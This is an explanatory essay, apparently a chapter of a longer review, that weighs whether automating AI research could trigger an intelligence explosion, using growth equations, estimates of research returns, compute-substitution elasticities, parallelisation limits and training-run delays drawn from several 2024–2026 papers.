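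The factory example concerns the wider economy, and the original essay contains little about automated AI research. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because many of the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the system, where better technical design cannot remove them. For example, clinical trials of a medical treatment can take 10 to 15 years, however clever the drug's designer is.

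This is a good reason to expect some benefits of AI to arrive slowly, but a weaker argument against an intelligence explosion. AI software could improve enormously inside a company while clinical trials took as long as ever. The obstacles would rule out an explosion only if they slowed down AI research itself. Narayanan and Kapoor also addressed research, writing that the field was "nowhere close to RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and faced more unsolved problems than they had realised. In a footnote to the same article, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves RSI.

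By 2026 Narayanan was more open to the possibility. In the keynote, Narayanan describes recursive self-improvement as achievable in the laboratory, but points out that the phrase covers very different things. At one extreme, a language model proposes many small changes to its own design, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work, which Narayanan compares to AutoML. At the other, AI systems replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI. Narayanan expects near-term gains mostly in qualities a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency.

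Narayanan argues that if AI took over building AI systems, people would move to evaluating them. In a rowing boat, the people who supply the power also steer. When engines replaced rowing, ships still needed crews, and steering and navigation became specialised jobs. AI research may change similarly, because each new ability of a general-purpose model has to be tested in the settings where it might be used, such as a court or a newsroom. Researchers also have to decide which qualities they want AI systems to have. In the keynote, Narayanan suggests that evaluation papers might deserve around half the programme of a machine-learning conference.

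Narayanan applied the idea to Anthropic in the September 2026 note, after the company published figures on how much of its AI R&D work Claude leads. Some readers took the rising share as a sign that an intelligence explosion was approaching. Narayanan replied that handing tasks to AI is different from automating a whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. Even if AI systems did every task that people can specify, people would still do the "interstitial tasks", the essential work between those tasks that is hard to write down as an instruction.

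The note also warns about measuring progress by output. By most measures, individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed, and AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas. This resembles Lambert's worry about repetitive agents, but applied to a whole research community.

The AI Futures Project replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which predicted that within two to ten years AI would enter a loop of self-improvement and become capable enough to make their arguments about its limits irrelevant. Applied to the expanding pie, this reply implies that new work need not go to people, because a system that learns an unfamiliar task as fast as a good researcher could take on each new task as it appears. AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* accepts half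 of the expanding-pie picture. It agrees that AI tools automate routine research tasks and also make new ones feasible, but it treats the comprehensive automation of research tasks as a matter of time.

Narayanan's claim about interstitial tasks is plausible for now, since OpenAI's intern still relies on people to define its problems. But it is hard to disprove, because once an AI system can do a task, anyone can say that the task must have been specifiable all along. Narayanan's claim that evaluation resists automation is easier to check, and it is only partly true. Toner and colleagues report that developers already use language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions, work that used to need human judgement. Deciding what a good system should be like is harder to automate.

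Narayanan also thinks people *should* keep the work of directing and checking AI research, because it lets them stay in control. The expanding pie is therefore partly a recommendation, unlike the bottleneck view. If people are a bottleneck only because AI systems lack some skill, they lose their place when the systems acquire it, whereas people who keep certain decisions on purpose can stay for as long as competition allows.

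The two camps tried to state their differences in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article published in Asterisk in November 2025. The *AI 2027* contributors expect progress to be continuous but to accelerate rapidly around the time AI systems automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual improvement from year to year.

### What each view predicts for the end of 2028

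AI research has already sped up. The evaluation organisation METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). A doubling fits all three views. Under Amdahl's law, making half of the work 100 times faster would roughly double the overall speed.

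If self-improvement is lossy, companies will use many more agents over the next two years and get less from each one they add. Lambert expected 2026 to feel like a huge step and the lossy period to last a few years. Progress by the end of 2028 should therefore look steady, and yearly gains should not increase by more each year. Lambert thinks AI could still become good enough to replace most remote workers without a takeoff. In a true fizzle, yearly gains would shrink even as AI systems did more of the research.

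In the bottleneck view, research can keep speeding up for a while, but the work that AI systems cannot do limits how fast it can go. AI systems would handle nearly all the coding and most routine experiments, and the pace would depend on how quickly people could choose directions, interpret unclear results and approve large training runs. The speed-up would then level off until AI systems learned one of those tasks, at which point it could jump.

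The expanding pie scenario sets no particular limit on how fast research can go. In this scenario, people's work changes but they stay central to research, and more of them evaluate models and decide what to build. Narayanan expects no sudden change even as the share of tasks led by AI approaches 100%.

Clark's forecast also falls due at the end of 2028. If an AI system builds its own successor without human help by then, hashcollision will have bet on the wrong side, and the claim that research still needs people will be hard to defend. Even so, the fizzle scenario could still be right, because the successor might be only slightly better than the system that built it.

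## Do research gains outpace the growing difficulty of new ideas?

An AI system could build its own successor without speeding up research much, because each improvement tends to leave harder discoveries to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which Chan and colleagues cite, found this pattern in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, which all needed substantially more research to maintain the same rate of progress. Those industries sustained their progress by hiring more researchers. Automated AI research would differ because improving the AI software also improves the research workforce.

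### The growth equation

To compare the rising difficulty with the growth of the automated workforce, Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is effective research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed workforce, each doubling of software quality takes 2^β times as long as the one before, so if β is 1, each takes twice as long. The equation leaves out computing power and data.

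Under full automation, the size of the workforce depends on the software. If doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, E is proportional to A, or E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (kA)^λ = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the speed of improvement relative to the current level:

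(1/A) × dA/dt = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the exponent on the right is positive, and the growth rate rises as the software improves. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Progress therefore accelerates when the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1.

The step from A to E is less certain when software improvements make AI researchers smarter rather than cheaper. Chan and colleagues assume that effective labour still grows in proportion to A, but they call this "potentially questionable", since nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth.

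In their worked example, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each time software quality doubles, the next doubling takes 2^1.01, or about 2.01, times as much work. But the workforce has also doubled, so it does 2^1.40, or about 2.64, times as much work per month. The next doubling therefore takes 76% as long as the last (2.01 ÷ 2.64).

The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements have recently needed to double the efficiency of AI training. The second takes about 3.4 months, the third 2.6 months, and the ninth only two weeks. Together, the nine doublings take:

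4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, software quality has risen about 500-fold, and progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

With r lowered to 0.8 and β unchanged, a doubled workforce gets through only 1.75 times as much work. That is not enough to make up for the extra difficulty, so each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. Nine doublings take a little over six years, by which time software is improving at less than a third of its original pace.

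Both calculations start from today's pace, so they leave out any initial jump in pace from adding millions of AI researchers. Eth and Davidson roughly guessed that full automation might shorten a doubling to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month, the accelerating sequence would finish in about four months and the slowing one in about 17. A large enough initial jump could therefore produce a 500-fold improvement within a year and a half, even with r below 1.

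### Estimating r from past progress

Nobody has fully automated AI research, so researchers have to estimate r from the period when people did it. The growth equation provides a method. If research effort and software quality have both grown at steady rates, then the extra effort must have exactly offset the extra difficulty, and:

λ × (growth rate of E) = β × (growth rate of A)

Rearranging this shows that r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software quality doubles three times while research effort doubles twice, r is 1.5.

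Ho and Whitfill (2025) made such estimates for three fields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They used the number of papers published in a field as a stand-in for research effort, and measured software quality by how little computing power the field's algorithms needed to reach a given level of performance. The table adds an earlier estimate for computer chess from *Estimating idea production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024).

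| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.53–1.12 |

The first three ranges are 90% intervals, and only the one for language models lies entirely above 1. Chess has the lowest central estimate and the narrowest range. It also has some of the best data, because ratings track the progress of chess programs over time, while for the other fields Ho and Whitfill had only a single average rate of improvement. Chess programs differ greatly from language models, so the result may not carry over, but it shows that r need not be above 1 in software.

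Chan and colleagues took their values of λ and β from Ho and Whitfill's averages across the three AI fields. Ho and Whitfill think the data may be good enough to estimate the ratio of the two exponents but not each one separately. They call a λ above 1 unrealistic, since it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. The exponents' individual values affect the 17-month figure because the pace of acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. If both exponents were half as large, r would still be 1.39, but each doubling would take 87% as long as the last, and progress would take about 32 months to become ten times faster.

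Counting papers is also an imperfect measure, because it is hard to decide which papers to include. Language models commonly use residual connections, which help information pass through a network's many layers and owe a great deal to computer vision research. A count of language papers misses that contribution, while a count of all AI papers includes many that have nothing to do with language models. The resulting estimate could be too high or too low, depending on whether the missing research grew faster or slower than the research counted.

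Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate, using OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Its computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Its combined research inputs, weighted by spending on each, grew about 3.2-fold a year, while the efficiency of training language models grew about threefold. That puts r just below 1. But this estimate leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also draws on. Academic research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r.

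The supply of chips also grew throughout the period, so an estimate that credits all the progress to better software may include gains that depended on more computing power. For example, the transformer, the design behind most language models, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small ones in small runs. Chan and colleagues conclude that r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips than the historical data suggest. Ho and Whitfill find that, under one common assumption about how labour and compute combine, holding research compute fixed would divide all their estimates by three and put them all below 1. The size of this correction depends on how easily research labour can replace research compute.

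Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only if the developer has enough computing power to use it. In that case, better algorithms would soon stop helping if the stock of chips were fixed. But they also suggest a reason for optimism, which is that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well at small scale, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

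The estimates also measure training efficiency, which is the computing power needed to build a system of a given ability. The size of an automated workforce depends more directly on running efficiency, the computing power needed to operate the system. The two may not improve at the same rate or respond equally to extra research.

Other omissions suggest that r could be higher. Most estimates cover only pre-training and ignore gains from post-training or from better software for tool use. They also treat a smarter researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, although even a huge number of mediocre researchers might never have an idea that one exceptional researcher would. If so, improvements in ability would add more to the workforce than the equation implies.

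### Capability and efficiency

In the growth equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that this would mean enough first-year computer science students could together outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, at AI research. Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, replaces the single measure of software quality with two. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI systems can do at all, and efficiency is how much work they do on those tasks for a given amount of computing power.

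Efficiency without capability runs into Amdahl's law, because the tasks that only people can do eventually set the pace.

Improving capability without efficiency also fails to keep research accelerating, in this case because the workforce stays the same size while ideas get harder to find. Suppose a company's chips can run AI researchers equivalent to 10,000 people. If the systems learn to do more kinds of tasks, the company can assign them more flexibly, and research may speed up for a while. But the company still has the equivalent of only 10,000 workers, and they have to cover more tasks.

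An explosion in this model therefore requires two kinds of returns to be above 1. Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Capability returns measure how quickly research removes the limit set by tasks that only people can do. The smaller of the two determines progress over the long run.

Tadepalli combines four measures of AI efficiency growth and estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at frontier companies grew almost as fast, at about 2.4-fold a year. Comparing the two rates gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45–2.52. A value of 1.07 means that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times more efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep up.

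Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses time horizons instead, and assumes that a system can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. Given the distribution of task lengths in METR's test suite, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. Tadepalli then counts only the 46% of time-horizon growth that an earlier analysis attributes to software, since the rest came from more computing power. This gives a capability return of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60–8.22.

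These central estimates put both returns above 1, but efficiency only just. To see how the uncertainties combine, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with a different set of plausible inputs. The median capability return was lower than the central estimate, at 2.01, and the outcomes were:

| Returns above 1 | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both (an explosion) | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
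| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The finding that efficiency is the weaker condition is more robust. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

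That ranking depends on the high estimate for capability, which assumes that only a task's length makes it hard to automate. Narayanan and other sceptics think that some work is hard to automate because people cannot easily specify or check it, however long it takes. If they are right, longer time horizons would let AI automate less of the remaining work than Tadepalli estimates, and capability could become the weaker condition. The model also leaves out research compute, and including it could make an explosion less likely.

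Tadepalli's model omits two other factors that could make an explosion more likely. First, it assumes people always keep some share of the tasks, however small, so it does not cover full automation. Second, it treats AI systems that choose research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task, although superhuman research taste drives much of the acceleration in *AI 2027*.

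### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of efficiency progress differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Two of the papers concern pre-training. The slowest figures come from *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025), which compares older model designs retrained with and without particular innovations. It found much slower progress in small training runs than in large ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) compares 231 models released between 2012 and 2023. The third paper, *The price of progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025), concerns the computing power needed to run models. It uses the prices of openly available models to estimate how quickly that requirement has fallen for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions.

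Broader measures tend to give higher figures. *Forecasting AI time horizon under compute slowdowns* (Whitfill et al., 2025) estimated progress across the whole process of developing a model. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which gives the highest figure.

The last column of the table shows what each estimate would imply for r if research effort grew 2.4-fold a year, the rate Tadepalli uses.

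| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, small runs (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.5-fold | 0.5 |
| Pre-training, frontier runs (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Pre-training, 2012–2023 (Ho and colleagues) | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Running a model at a fixed score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Whole development process (Whitfill and colleagues) | 3.5-fold | 1.5 |
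| Training, as in the 17-month example (Chan and colleagues) | 6.3-fold | 2.1 |
| Whole development process (Epoch AI) | 10-fold | 2.7 |

The implied values are only roughly comparable, because the estimates cover different years and research effort grew at different rates across them. Even so, the choice of efficiency measure alone can move r from well below 1 to well above it. Most of the estimates point to a value above 1, but the smallest deserves some weight in a debate about fixed chips because it comes from training runs that use little computing power.

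Running efficiency is the most relevant measure for the size of an automated workforce, but its estimate is among the least certain. The estimate is based on a small set of models over about a year and a half, and its 90% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues note that public estimates of training compute have been uncertain for models released since 2024. AI companies could narrow the interval by publishing how much computing power their recent models used.

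### How close current systems are

The calculations by Chan and colleagues and by Ho and Whitfill apply to a future in which AI systems do all the research. Cunningham and eight other economists ask whether the feedback loop could already be strong enough to sustain itself. They call acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems can speed up progress in AI capabilities without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Chan and colleagues regard self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion.

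The strength of the loop is the product of three quantities:

1. how much algorithms improve when research effort grows,
2. how much AI capabilities rise when algorithms improve, and
3. how much research effort grows when AI capabilities rise.

If the product is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one. Cunningham and colleagues set the first quantity at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. For the second, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. They estimate that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points on this index.

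They have almost no direct evidence on the third quantity, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. Each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.8, are one point apart, so Anthropic would meet the condition if adopting the newer model raised its research productivity by at least 15%.

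Cunningham and colleagues gauge how far away this is by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower on the index. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points averages about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to average 15%.

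The real figure is probably lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their own gains. Research also depends on computing power, so making people faster does not speed it up in proportion. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the last five points alone had doubled productivity, they would have added about 15% each. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return to each point is increasing, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues take the same analysis as a sign that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

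The threshold is uncertain because it depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms had improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, with everything else in the calculation unchanged, each point would need to add only about 7%, and the 9% estimate would already be enough. If they had improved only 1.5-fold a year, the threshold would be above 40%. Research inputs may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR, two of the nine economists describe the calculation as "very loose and meant to be a first draft". The calculation is better evidence that the loop was not far above the threshold in mid-2026 than that it was safely below it.

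Crossing the threshold might also produce only a temporary spurt. Some parts of AI development have little room left to improve. For example, if the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, research can at most double its efficiency. Other parts may be harder for AI systems to improve, and Amdahl's law then limits efficiency as well as speed. If training a model has two equally expensive steps and AI systems can improve only one, they can cut the total cost by at most half.

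Cunningham and colleagues think "narrow" capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term than "broad" ones. AI systems might keep getting better at easily checked work, such as improving algorithms, without improving as fast at everything else. The acceleration could still spread to other capabilities if the systems discovered, say, a way for models to learn from very few examples.

Feedback loops outside software could also strengthen a weak software loop. If better AI earns a company more money, the company can buy more chips, which help it build still better AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines feedback loops of this kind across the economy. In its simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. This explosion would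 depend on a growing supply of chips, so it would not count as software-driven. But it means that an r below 1 for software alone does not rule out every kind of intelligence explosion.

### Limits on working in parallel

The growth equation also has the weakness that it sets no limit on how fast progress can go if enough researchers work at once. Ho and Whitfill point out that even an infinite number of Alec Radfords could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

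Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI and a co-author of Cunningham and colleagues' paper, examines this problem in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A company that doubles its factories, workers and materials can make at least twice as many goods by doing the same thing twice. Doubling a research team may not double its useful results, because if both halves discover the same algorithm, the second discovery is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers speed up progress only if somebody can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

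Two features of AI research make this difficult. Some work has to happen in sequence, because some calculations in a training run depend on earlier ones. Researchers also have to coordinate. A million of them are useful only if they can make different plans, learn from each other's results and spread themselves across promising directions. Trammell attributes the repetitiveness of AI agents, which Lambert also noted, to their shared biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

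Better tools can raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. Trammell calls these tools parallelization technology, and cites software for coordinating teams of AI agents as an example. In Trammell's model, whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for using them in parallel, limits progress. Even if r is above 1, there are then three possible outcomes:

- If the technology improves at least as fast as the workforce grows, an explosion happens as the standard equation predicts.
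- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than AI software as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to support steady growth, automation may raise the speed of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Historical estimates of r cannot distinguish between these outcomes, because human research teams never grew fast enough to test the limit. But if algorithms have improved more slowly than research effort has grown, an explosion with fixed inputs would not happen in Trammell's model either. An r above 1 is therefore necessary for such an explosion but not sufficient.

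Because AI researchers are easy to copy, they should also be easier to coordinate than people in some ways. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together. Developers might eventually also make AI teams more varied in their thinking than human teams. Both changes could raise the limit far beyond the size of today's research teams, though neither would remove it.

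Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed period, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model often used for tests. A related METR experiment, described by Cunningham and colleagues, varied how much money agents could spend on this problem. The agents found cheap improvements early, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers continued to bring gains. This suggests that adding more of those agents would not have helped much. But the experiment tested only one small problem, and its results cannot distinguish the difficulty of working in parallel from the agents' inability to find harder improvements.

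Even if AI systems coordinate perfectly, r must eventually fall below 1, because any fixed set of chips can do only a finite amount of useful work. Nobody knows how far away that point is. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that efficiency could improve by between a million and ten million billion times after full automation, which it equates to 6–16 years of progress at recent rates. The 17-month example requires about a 500-fold improvement. If Forethought's range is even roughly right, progress could become ten times faster long before it reached the hardware's limits, provided r stayed above 1 until then.

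## Can computing power and time hold progress back?

A company could run short of chips for experiments, or spend most of its time waiting for results, long before AI software reached the limits of its hardware. Either problem could stop an intelligence explosion even with r above 1, because the growth equation includes only researchers. Automation makes researchers cheap, but it does not by itself add chips or shorten training runs.

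### Three uses for the same chips

An AI company needs chips for experiments, for the final training of its models and for running finished models, some of which serve customers while others now do research. Companies publish little about how they divide their chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024.

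AI researchers' coding agents are a newer and fast-growing source of demand for chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of these agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month by October 2026. At that pace, use would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the agents would soon need chips now used for other work.

A chip that is running an AI researcher cannot test that researcher's ideas at the same time. If a company moves chips from experiments to running AI researchers, it gets more ideas but runs fewer tests. If it takes the chips from final training instead, its next model arrives later or turns out weaker. If it takes them from serving customers, it loses revenue, and customers want more computing power than they can get. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster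 than supply.

Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. But according to the compute-bottleneck argument, those researchers would still have to share about the same number of useful experiments.

### How far researchers can replace compute

Economists often describe such trade-offs with a constant-elasticity production function. For AI research it takes this form:

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

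F is research effort, which combines research compute (K) and research labour (L). The weight γ (gamma) sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution.

The formula becomes much simpler with compute fixed at 1 and equal weights of 0.5. If σ is 0.5, it reduces to:

F = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/L)

Ten times the labour then gives 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8 times the research effort. Adding more labour can only shrink the term 0.5/L towards zero, so even an unlimited workforce gives no more than 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. If σ is 2, the formula becomes:

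F = (0.5 + 0.5 × √L)²

Now ten times the labour gives 4.3 times the effort, and effort has no upper limit. The table also shows the middle case, where σ is exactly 1 and effort grows with the square root of labour.

| Research labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |
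| Unlimited | 2 | No limit | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu work out what each case would mean for a software-driven explosion. If σ is above 1, labour can make up for the missing compute, and an explosion requires only that r be above 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r has to be above 2. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. But if they did, a human workforce of constant size could set off an explosion without AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

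However, the ceiling can be high even when the elasticity is below 1. With equal weights, it is 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, 16 at 0.8 and 512 at 0.9. A company with 16 times its original research effort could initially do a year's research in about three weeks. Acceleration would eventually stop, but progress might first speed up enough to count as an intelligence explosion. Getting near the ceiling would take an enormous workforce. At an elasticity of 0.8, a thousand times the labour gives only about half of the maximum.

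### What AI companies' choices suggest

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu studied how four companies combined staff and chips: OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. This gave them 27 data points, each covering one company in one year. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from financial statements and job listings, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips.

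The method relies on changes in relative prices. If chips become cheaper compared with researchers and companies switch heavily to chips, the two are probably easy to substitute for each other. If companies keep roughly the same mix whatever the prices, they probably need both in fixed proportions.

Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee. A model that counts raw computing power gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that companies use about six times as much compute per employee each time wages double relative to the price of compute. This suggests that a large automated workforce could make good progress with a fixed stock of chips.

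But companies might have bought the extra compute because they needed larger experiments to learn anything useful about their growing frontier models. Whitfill and Wu tried an alternative model based on the number of experiments a company could run at close to frontier scale. Chips became cheaper, but frontier training runs grew so quickly that the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages. In this model, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

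They repeated both estimates with different data:

| Data used | Elasticity, raw compute | Elasticity, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 data points | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar throughout, but the estimate of 0.89 in the last row is below the threshold of 1. It is close enough that the true value could be 1 or slightly more. Even if the true value is 0.89, the ceiling on research effort would be over 300 times the starting level, assuming equal weights.

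The frontier-experiments estimate has a more serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on the report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes research compute rise in step with the size of training runs. Once the calculation accounts for that size, only changes in headcount are left for prices to explain. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed much over time.

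The raw-compute model has better data, but taking the size of training runs into account completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if the model described research correctly. Both models also extrapolate from a period when companies hired at an ordinary pace, so neither can show directly what would happen if a company suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers.

### Learning more from each experiment

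The dispute is therefore about whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs. Chan and colleagues conclude that, if experiments do have to grow, the limited data available suggest a software-driven explosion is not possible.

More efficient algorithms would not solve this problem by themselves. Suppose a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality. Each existing experiment now needs half as much, but the company can also use the method to train a much better frontier model. If experiments have to keep up with that model, they will need as much computing power as before, and the company can't run any more of them.

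One reply is that researchers can learn from runs far below frontier scale, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties. If a company uses a third as much compute for research as for training, then for every frontier run it could do about 333 experiments at a thousandth of the scale, but only a third of one at full scale.

The whole automated workforce would still have to share those 333 experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed ability to extrapolate leaves the conditions for an explosion unchanged, because it raises the number of experiments only once. To escape the bottleneck this way, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, learning from experiments at a ten-thousandth of full scale, then at even smaller scales.

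Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly produce better ways to extrapolate from small runs to large ones. But forecasting how a familiar design will perform in a larger run is easier than judging whether a new design is worth scaling up. For instance, a company that tested the transformer only in small runs could have underestimated it.

Researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully. If one experiment in twenty leads to an improvement and better research taste raises that to one in five, the same chips produce four times as many improvements. In this example, the speed-up could never exceed a factor of twenty, because every experiment would then be succeeding.

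Some research needs few or no large experiments. A programmer can often check within minutes whether a faster piece of training code gives the same results as the old one. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that discovered algorithms that cut language models' training time by 1%. Halving the training time would take about 70 improvements of that size. An automated workforce might find them quickly, but it would eventually run out of inefficient code to fix. Chan and colleagues also suggest that research could move towards methods that rely less on compute. They regard the evidence on compute as mixed and say that settling the question will take more data.

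### Waiting for results

A company with plenty of chips would still have to wait for some results. Suppose a line of research needs ten experiments, each based on the results of the one before. Each experiment runs for a week, and people need another week to interpret it and prepare the next. AI systems that did the people's work instantly would cut the total from twenty weeks to ten, but adding more of them would not shorten it further.

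Training runs are probably the longest such wait. If every new model needed a three-month run, a company could produce at most four generations a year, however quickly its AI researchers worked between runs.

Besides repeated post-training, the main way round this is to use gains in training efficiency to shorten the runs. If efficiency doubles, a company can reach the old level of capability in about six weeks instead of three months, but it gives up the better model that three months of training would have produced. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

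*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines how these delays would change the mathematics of an explosion. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous. In the 17-month example, where each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, the equation would produce infinitely good software after about 19 months if nothing intervened. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Nobody expects software to become infinitely good, but the models that predict a singularity also predict extreme acceleration before it.

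Ord replaces continuous improvement with separate rounds and calls the length of a round the generation time. If the generation time has a minimum, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite improvement, so the total improvement by that date is also finite. A singularity is therefore impossible, however quickly the improvements grow.

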